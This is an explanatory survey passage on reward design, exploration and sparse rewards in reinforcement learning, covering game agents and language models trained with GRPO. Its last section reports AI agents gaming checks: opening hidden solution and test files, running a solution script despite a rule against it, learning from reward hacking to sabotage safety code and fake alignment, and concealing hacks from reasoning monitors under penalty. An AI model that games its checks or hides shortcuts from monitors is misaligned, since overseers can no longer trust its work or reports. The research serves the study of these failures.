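Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. PPO's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which should have favoured the humans. When the search started from a human reward, it produced a better reward than both the human one and the one Eureka wrote without it. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. This fits the Hungry Thirsty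 experiment, in which experts graded situations sensibly but still wrote rewards whose best policy was wrong.

The search uses the fitness function to choose among candidates. If fitness measures only success or failure and no candidate leads to a success, they all score zero. Ma and colleagues therefore split their hardest task, spinning a pen in a robot hand, into two stages themselves. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random positions and then practised the full spin. An agent trained on the full spin from the start did not complete a single cycle.

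Training time is the other limit. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) estimate that a full search on a robot control task takes hundreds of hours, since every candidate reward needs its own training run. In a later method that organises the search as a tree, they found that 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their alternative keeps every result and lets a language-model agent look through them before it writes the next batch. With the same number of candidates, it raised the success rate on ten two-handed tasks by 29.9% over the average of the earlier methods.

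### Judging events in a game

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, replaced the human judges in preference learning with a language model. They tested this on NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. Between 10% and 20% of the game's screens show a short message, such as "The door opens."

The researchers collected messages from agents at various stages of training and asked Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which of two messages was the better sign. A reward model learned from the answers through the usual Bradley-Terry formula. The agent then received

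bonus = r(message) / N(message)^β, if r(message) is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where r is the reward model's score, N counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode, and β sets how fast the bonus fades. If β is 1, the tenth "The door opens." earns a tenth of the first, so opening and closing one door soon stops paying.

Agents trained on this bonus alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. In tasks that gave reward only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, agents trained with the task reward alone, or with RND, never succeeded, while agents trained with Motif made significant progress. RND ended up ahead on the easiest version, which required reaching only the second level. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a message about a door earns reward before the agent has seen what lies behind it. The bonus resembles a value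 function in that respect, and it makes credit assignment easier as well as exploration.

The hardest task gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deeper than the fifth level. Adding Motif's bonus to the task reward produced a success rate of about 30%, the first real progress without demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It waited, often for thousands of steps, until it met a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed close to another monster without attacking until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle, which the environment counted as success.

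Agents trained only on the task reward never found this trick, probably because they could not survive long enough. The researchers call the effect *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards that are harmless separately produce bad behaviour together. The flaw was in the task reward, as with the endless gems in Montezuma's Revenge, and the bonus supplied the skills needed to exploit it. Slightly rewording the prompt to Llama 2 made the agent go down into the dungeon and look for the real oracle instead. It would have been hard to predict from the two prompts which one would lead to the trick.

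### Proposing skills to practise

A language model can also supply the list of stages. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) has the model read a game's source code and write a small program for each skill. The program contains a test for success and a list of prerequisites, each paired with an earlier skill that provides it. To craft a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent needs wood, stone and a nearby crafting table. If it has wood but no stone, the program switches to "mine stone", and if it lacks the wooden pickaxe needed to mine stone, to "craft wooden pickaxe". The agent earns a reward for each skill it completes on the way. A proposed skill joins the collection only if a copy of the agent improves at it by at least five percentage points in a trial.

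The researchers tested this on Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter, after deleting every reference to the game's 22 achievements from the code. After 100 million steps, the median success rate across the achievements was 94.8%, compared with 15.8% for the better of two earlier methods that also propose their own goals. The averages were closer, at 67.2% and about 39%. The agent made iron tools in over 94% of attempts and mined diamonds in 16%. When each program instead listed all its steps in a fixed order, the median fell to 38.9% with the same trained agent, so choosing the next step from the current situation accounts for much of the gain.

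*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a goal and works backwards. A language model reads the game's manual and proposes skills, each with its requirements and effects. A planner chains the skills together, and PPO trains them one at a time, moving on when a skill succeeds 30% of the time. The language model then compares its proposals with the first successful attempts and corrects them.

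The model's first plan required 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before the agent looked for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. The corrections raised the share of episodes in which the agent collected a diamond from 67.3% to 88.2% after a billion steps. The best ordinary agent reached 46.9%, and PPO did no better with RND (34.5%) than without it (35.4%). Those agents were also learning every other achievement in the game, so part of SCALAR's lead comes from concentrating on one target.

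In the full version of Craftax, SCALAR reached the Gnomish Mines, two floors below the surface, in 9.1% of episodes, while the ordinary agents never did. Without restarting from saved states, a technique Go-Explore also uses, SCALAR reached the mines in only 1.3% of episodes. It also entered the dungeon, one floor below the surface, less often than most of the other agents (58% against 77–97%). It skipped fighting zombies on the surface because no stage required it, so it missed practice that would have helped underground.

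Neither system has outdone large-scale training alone. Cornelisse's PPO agent descended six levels with 20 billion training steps and no language model. A language model can also play the game directly, but one that did so scored only 6.7 on Bornemann and colleagues' four hardest benchmarks, where CODE-SHARP scored 50.5. They concluded that language models are better used to organise learning. Results from newer models make that conclusion less certain. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports a single run in which OpenAI's Astra, with a memory system and maximum reasoning effort, earned 51.4% of the maximum reward in Craftax within 2,304 steps.

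### Nine grid tasks, five kinds of reward

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* puts machine-written rewards next to the alternatives on nine MiniGrid tasks. Every agent used PPO for 3,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine-made rewards, either in one attempt or with up to three revisions. Before each revision, an agent trained for 500 episodes on the current reward. Automatic checks then looked for signs of trouble, such as high reward with little success, and passed a warning to the model. The table gives the percentage of successes in the last 100 episodes:

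| Task | No shaping | Hand-written | RND | Model, one attempt | Model, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 | 38.2 | 54.4 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 13.2 | 85.3 | 99.7 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 58.3 | 97.6 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 18.9 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 | 31.2 | 86.7 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.9 | 23.3 |
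| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Machine-written rewards helped most in tasks with obvious stages, such as getting a key and then opening a door. In LavaGap and FourRooms, which are mainly about finding a way through, no added reward beat the plain task reward. Nothing worked in the last two tasks, one with a ball blocking the door and one with six rooms in a row.

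The most damaging fault in the one-attempt rewards was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever is worth up to 2, twice the maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Another gave 0.01 per step for holding the key until the door was open, which rewarded the agent for leaving the door closed. After the revisions removed that per-step reward and made other changes, success reached 99%. The model also sometimes used the wrong numbers for actions, but this stopped once the prompt described the interface completely.

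The table understates RND's performance. The researchers gave its bonus a fixed weight of 0.1 in every task. When they tried 0.01, RND solved DoorKey-5×5 every time, though none of the three weights they tried got it above 1% on DoorKey-8×8. Training was also short. Even at 1,000 steps each, 3,000 episodes total 3 million steps, while NovelD had up to 120 million for its MiniGrid results. The machine-written rewards could also use the agent's exact position and what it was carrying, which RND's bonus did not. So although the table is good evidence about what helps quickly when a program can detect the stages, we can't conclude much from it about novelty bonuses in general.

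### Does revision help, or just a better prompt?

Several controls in the same study make it doubtful that the jump from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 came from the model learning from its mistakes.

Most of the variation on that task came from which reward the model wrote, since some rewards worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. If each reward has a 58.3% chance of being good, at least one of three independent rewards will be good 93% of the time. In the experiment, writing three rewards independently and keeping the best gave 92.3%.

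The revision prompt also contained a standing list of common mistakes, which the one-attempt prompt lacked. When revisions came with performance figures but neither the list nor the warnings, success on KeyCorridor was only 11.5%. Restoring the list without the warnings brought it to 70.7%. So the researchers ran a stricter test, in which the model had the list and a full description of the interface from the start:

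| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first attempt | DoorKey-8×8, revised | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

Five of the six differences favour revision, but none is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Haiku, a small Eureka-style search using the same number of model calls and training episodes did slightly better than the diagnostic method on both tasks, but these differences were also within the noise.

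Extra training time does not explain the original gains, since an agent without shaping reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 when it trained for the same total number of episodes. A machine-written reward clearly helps there. The case for revising the reward is weaker, partly because the 86.7% on KeyCorridor is fragile. The same model got 46.5% with the fuller prompt.

### Knowing which stages matter

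The argument for using language models is that they can tell a useful stage from a merely unfamiliar one. The comparisons with RND in NetHack and DoorKey-8×8 support this, as does a more direct test in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026), where an agent had 256 goals in Craftax to choose from. A common rule, practising whatever is improving fastest, cannot rank goals the agent has never achieved and does not account for what a skill makes possible later.

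Before training, a language model estimated how much each goal would help with others. Suppose gathering wood helps with making a pickaxe at a strength of 0.8, and the pickaxe helps with mining iron at 0.8. Each link is also multiplied by 0.9, so progress on wood gets credit for 0.8² × 0.9², or about half, of iron's importance. When only one distant goal counted, this method led to substantial progress on targets where the ordinary rule made little or none. When all 256 goals counted equally, the gains were modest for an agent that used only basic actions and larger for one that could reuse whole skills.

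A model's knowledge from text can also be wrong for a particular game. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, first trained their model on examples from Craftax-Classic, because untuned models may suggest goals that don't suit the situation. Zabounidis and colleagues tested the problem by changing recipes. When an iron pickaxe needed two pieces of iron instead of one, SCALAR's success rate at collecting diamonds fell from 88% to 5%, but it recovered to 86% once the model could use the agent's attempts to correct its plan. The manual also didn't mention that growing a plant takes about 600 steps, during which the agent has to eat, drink and sleep. The corrections added this information, and without them the agent never grew a plant.

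Even a model that names the right stages has to attach rewards to them, and those rewards are proxies that may change which policy is optimal. One fix is to use the model's judgements as a potential for reward shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* says this preserves the optimal policy even if the potential keeps changing during training. But *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can still steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

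Potential-based shaping would not have removed the hallucination trick either. Klissarov and colleagues dealt with it by changing the task reward to count success only when the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still performed well, but its success rate was lower.

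## Do the same problems arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes the model the agent. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action as the next token, and the policy as the model itself. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, so a model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback. Discounting is less of a problem than in Minecraft, because developers commonly set the discount factor to 1.

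### Sampling answers and checking them

In mathematics and programming, developers often use a *verifiable reward*, which an automatic check computes. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The best-known training method for such rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, typically 8 or 16.
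2. The check gives each answer a reward.
3. Each answer gets an advantage by comparison with the rest of its group:

   advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

4. The model raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. As in PPO, a limit keeps each update small.

The group average replaces the value function that PPO has to learn. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58.

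If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, just as an agent in the DoorKey grid learns nothing until it first reaches the goal. The model also learns nothing from a group of eight correct answers. The share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers is 57% when the model solves a problem 10% of the time, but only 0.8% when it solves the problem 0.1% of the time.

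A model can also fall into this state during training. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a variant of GRPO, and its accuracy on a set of maths problems dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1%. Because nearly every answer was wrong, most updates carried no signal, and the model never recovered.

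### Pretraining does most of the exploring

Language models can learn from such sparse rewards because they have already learned to predict text before reinforcement learning begins. This *pretraining* makes some answers far more likely than others, so the models don't start from random behaviour.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much depends on that starting point. They rewarded models only for producing one exact 14-word film quotation. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and assuming one token per word, a policy that picked tokens at random would succeed less than once in 10⁷² attempts. The pretrained models did much better, though not all of them:

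| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. Clay and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples until it produced the quotation 42.8% of the time, and the same reinforcement learning raised that rate to 100%. When they first trained Qwen2-7B to avoid the quotation, its success rate stayed at zero during reinforcement learning. Changing only the starting probability therefore determined whether reinforcement learning worked, which is strong evidence that pretraining supplied the exploration.

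OpenAI's VPT agent worked similarly in Minecraft, where it learned to collect logs by imitating human players before reinforcement learning began. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, which raises the concern that a capable model could influence its own training by choosing what to try.

### New abilities or better odds?

If training mostly reinforces answers the model already gives, it may make the model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a problem is correct. They sample *n* answers, count the number *c* that are correct, and calculate

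pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen answers are wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 64, pass@1 is 3% and pass@32 is 75%. A low *k* measures reliability, and a high *k* comes closer to measuring what the model can solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. According to Clay and colleagues, the trained models did better at small *k* (few attempts per problem), but the original models caught up as *k* grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mainly helps a model find solutions it could already reach.

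The two curves are consistent with each other. Suppose the original model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 80%, while pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 80%.

Experiments with random rewards also suggest that training can work by sharpening. Other researchers had found that Qwen models sometimes improved at mathematics when trained on rewards that had nothing to do with their answers. Clay and colleagues reproduced this with a narrow set of maths prompts. They argue that random rewards reinforce whatever the model already tends to say, which helps if it is usually right. With OLMo 3, another model, random rewards on 100 maths prompts cut accuracy on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%. A random reward contains no information about the right answer, so the gains with Qwen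 can't have come from learning new mathematics.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that agents using tools are different. For example, finding the nationality of a film's director takes two searches, and the second depends on the result of the first. More attempts cannot help an agent that is allowed only one search per attempt. They therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts with up to *T* rounds of searching each.

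They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same 200 questions. One version used GRPO with a reward only for the correct answer, and the other imitated expert searches. On 100 test questions that needed two dependent searches, with up to five rounds allowed, the results were:

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 77% |
| Imitation | 27.4% | 73% |
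| GRPO | 33.5% | 81% |

The GRPO model was slightly worse on a single attempt and better over many, the reverse of the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent new capabilities.

The evidence for that is weak. The GRPO model solved five questions that the original did not, and failed on one that the original solved. If each of those six questions were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. On maths problems outside the training data, each model solved three that the other did not. And a model that can answer a question 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so the original model may have been able to solve some of the "newly solved" questions and failed by chance.

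Zhai and colleagues' own explanation also fits a milder conclusion. They found that training shifted probability among strategies the original model already had, and mostly changed how the agent used what it had found. The evidence from the comparison with imitation is stronger. GRPO solved nine questions that imitation did not, and missed one that imitation solved. Imitation also cut the average number of distinct search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while GRPO raised it slightly to 46.

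### A novelty bonus for a search agent

The same study tested a novelty bonus, similar to count-based exploration, in one run. An attempt earned an extra 0.1 if it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved. A GPU memory conflict stopped the run at step 700 of 1,000. At that point, the agent solved 78 of the 100 questions when given 64 attempts at each. The agent trained without the bonus solved 81, but it had trained for all 1,000 steps.

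Zhai and colleagues call the result indicative, but even that may be too strong. The agent without a bonus was also at 78 after 850 steps, so the missing steps could explain the whole gap. The agent evidently didn't need a bonus to make progress, but the test doesn't show whether a bonus would have helped. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a bonus had little room to help, since the original model already tried about 40 different search sequences per question.

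GRPO could also make such a bonus stronger than it looks. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and one earns a bonus of 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. The small weight meant to keep the bonus secondary therefore has no effect when every answer is wrong, which is when the model most needs guidance.

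### When the answers become too similar

Successful training normally lowers a model's entropy, because the model becomes more confident in answers that work. In *entropy collapse*, this drop is sharp and happens early, before the model has found the best answers it could. The answers in a group then become so alike that there is little to compare.

The usual remedy is the entropy bonus described earlier for game-playing agents. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why it becomes fragile when a language model writes long answers. An agent that chooses evenly among four actions in a grid still does something sensible fairly often. Qwen2.5-7B chooses among 152,064 tokens at each step, and on average fewer than five of them have a probability above one in a million. Raising entropy therefore moves probability from a few reasonable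 tokens to a huge number of unreasonable ones.

The bonus also applies pressure at every token. Suppose it raises the chance of a nonsensical token to 0.01% at each step. A 100-token answer then contains one about 1% of the time, but an 8,000-token answer does so 55% of the time, and the rest of the answer builds on the mistake. An agent that acts at random on the way to a distant frontier gets derailed in a similar way. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a bonus weight of 0.05 could push the model towards choosing tokens evenly, while a very small weight hardly encouraged exploration.

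Their alternative, Info-GRPO, aims for variety between answers and confidence within each one. For half of the 16 answers in a group, the prompt includes a random number, such as one from 1 to 10. Training then maximises this term alongside the reward:

0.5 × entropy without the number − entropy with the number

The model can satisfy both parts by using different numbers to select different lines of reasoning. Across four models, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with plain GRPO. Averaged over five sets of maths problems, one model improved by 3.5 points, from 62.5% to 66.0%, but another improved by only 0.2 points.

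*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) avoids an exploration bonus by training the model on the best of *K* answers, much as RePPO does for game-playing agents. A correct answer earns credit for how much it improves on *K* − 1 others. With *K* = 8, that credit is the chance that the other seven are all wrong, which is 93% if the model solves the problem 1% of the time and less than 1% if it solves it half the time. Training therefore concentrates on rare successes. The method raised average pass@256 by 5.2% on one model and 2.4% on another, compared with an earlier method with the same aim. It still needs at least one correct answer.

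A model can perform well even when its entropy is low. Yu and colleagues trained models with six methods and found that entropy did not predict accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of a standard set of maths problems. Entropy tended to be higher in wrong answers than in right ones, so a fall in entropy may simply mean that the model makes fewer mistakes. It is more worrying when a model loses different ways to reach a correct answer, and this happened to some degree in every trained model they could assess. They ran each method only once per model size, so their rankings of the methods are uncertain, but entropy was a poor guide to accuracy at both sizes.

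### A long task that needed a restart

Long tasks with tools combine sparse rewards with very long answers. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and examines images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Another language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1, and smaller hand-written reward terms penalised behaviour such as repeating a search.

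When the agent was allowed 75 rounds from the start, its early results were about the same as with 25 rounds, and then they got worse. A weak agent that has lost track of a question mostly keeps failing in the extra rounds. The researchers therefore began with 25 rounds and moved to 50 and then 75 as the agent improved. For the first five steps, a larger model also scored individual tokens, which gave the agent feedback on answers that earned little reward.

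Later, entropy fell sharply while the reward stopped rising. Tai and colleagues resumed training from a copy of the agent saved at step 20, after raising the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cutting the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and by step 25 the agent answered 42.3% of a set of validation questions correctly, a higher score than the original run had reached.

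The recovery shows that the agent could still learn more after the plateau. It's unclear whether the stronger bonus caused the recovery, because the learning rate changed at the same time. Beukman and colleagues' stalled robot controllers began to improve again after smaller updates alone. Separating the two causes would take more runs, and runs were slow because producing the answers for a single training step took up to 36 minutes.

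### Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

As in other multi-stage tasks, the chance of solving a reasoning problem shrinks with each step it requires. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. It gets all five right about once in 1,000 attempts, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. But 90% of groups contain at least one attempt with the first step right, so a reward for each correct step gives the model something to learn from almost immediately.

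A *process reward model* provides such rewards by judging the steps of an answer. It can learn from steps that people have marked as right or wrong, but this marking is expensive. A cheaper method finishes the solution many times from each step and labels the step by how often the result is correct, though Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these labels are often worse than human ones. The frequency of correct results estimates the value of a partial solution, so rewarding the model for changes in this estimate would be a form of potential-based shaping.

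Clay and colleagues tested step rewards on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. A language model judged each attempt and gave partial credit for any of five key steps in the known solution, with later steps earning much more. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training on the final answer alone raised this to 10.2%, and training with the step rewards raised it to 92.2%. Some of the trained model's successful solutions differed from the one the researchers had used in their examples.

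They argue that the limit Yue and colleagues observed comes from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. The result supports this for behaviour that is rare at first. It gives weaker support to their further claim that dense rewards can teach behaviour the model almost never produces, because this model could already solve the problem about once in 25 attempts. When they first trained the model to avoid the right answer, so that it succeeded 0% of the time, step rewards taught it some of the steps, but it still never solved the problem.

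Their reward was also unusually easy to design, because they had a single problem and knew its solution. In the quotation task, they replaced the sparse, all-or-nothing reward with one for getting close to the right text. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 10% to nearly 50%. But a model they had already fine-tuned on the quotation did worse with the new reward than with the sparse one, probably because almost-correct text received nearly as much reward as the exact words.

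Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain why the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned rewards when it trained a model to reason. They feared that the model would exploit a neural reward model during large-scale training, as in the over-optimisation experiments described earlier. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. Rewarding individual steps posed a further problem, because they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. They instead used rule-based checks of the answer and its format, so they depended on the pretrained model to find correct answers by itself.

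### Passing the check without doing the task

An automatic check is harder to fool than a learned reward, but it still measures only part of the intended goal. A test suite checks whether a program produces certain outputs, and a model can sometimes produce them without solving the problem.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks in which agents work at a computer's command line. Three leading models were told to find shortcuts that would pass each task's check, without seeing the check's code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. This figure measures how many checks models can beat when they try, and is only weak evidence of how often they do so unprompted.

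Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested models without telling them to cheat. They took 89 tasks from a standard set and added a folder named "admin" containing the solution and the tests. A monitoring program recorded any access to those files, so the researchers did not need a person or another model to judge what had happened. They then varied the warning in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed the files:

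| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be a leak" | "Do not open solutions or tests" | "Do not read admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

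The column headings paraphrase the warnings. Roth and colleagues consider the first, vague warning the most realistic, because a designer usually doesn't know in advance which shortcuts exist. This warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but did not help with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Opening the files is easier to excuse in the runs without a warning, because the folder's note described the files but did not forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. In a run with an explicit rule, GLM-5.2 had already executed the solution script when it reasoned that the rule prohibited only reading the files. The monitoring also missed any shortcut that did not involve the folder, so the true rates may be higher.

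Agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks. In training, seven honest attempts at a hard problem might fail while one shortcut passes. GRPO would then give the shortcut an advantage of 2.65 and make all the honest attempts less likely. As with the endless gems in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent is most likely to exploit a flaw in the reward when legitimate reward is hardest to find.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on its training tasks. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training runs that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging code for safety research and pretending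 to share its developers' aims. When the training prompts described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The study shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but because the researchers supplied the hints and chose vulnerable tasks, it didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

An obvious response is to penalise cheating whenever the model mentions it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often state there that they are taking a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which such a penalty also affected the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of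 the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but anyone who relied on its reasoning to catch them would have missed about four times as many as at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention a smaller share of its hacks.
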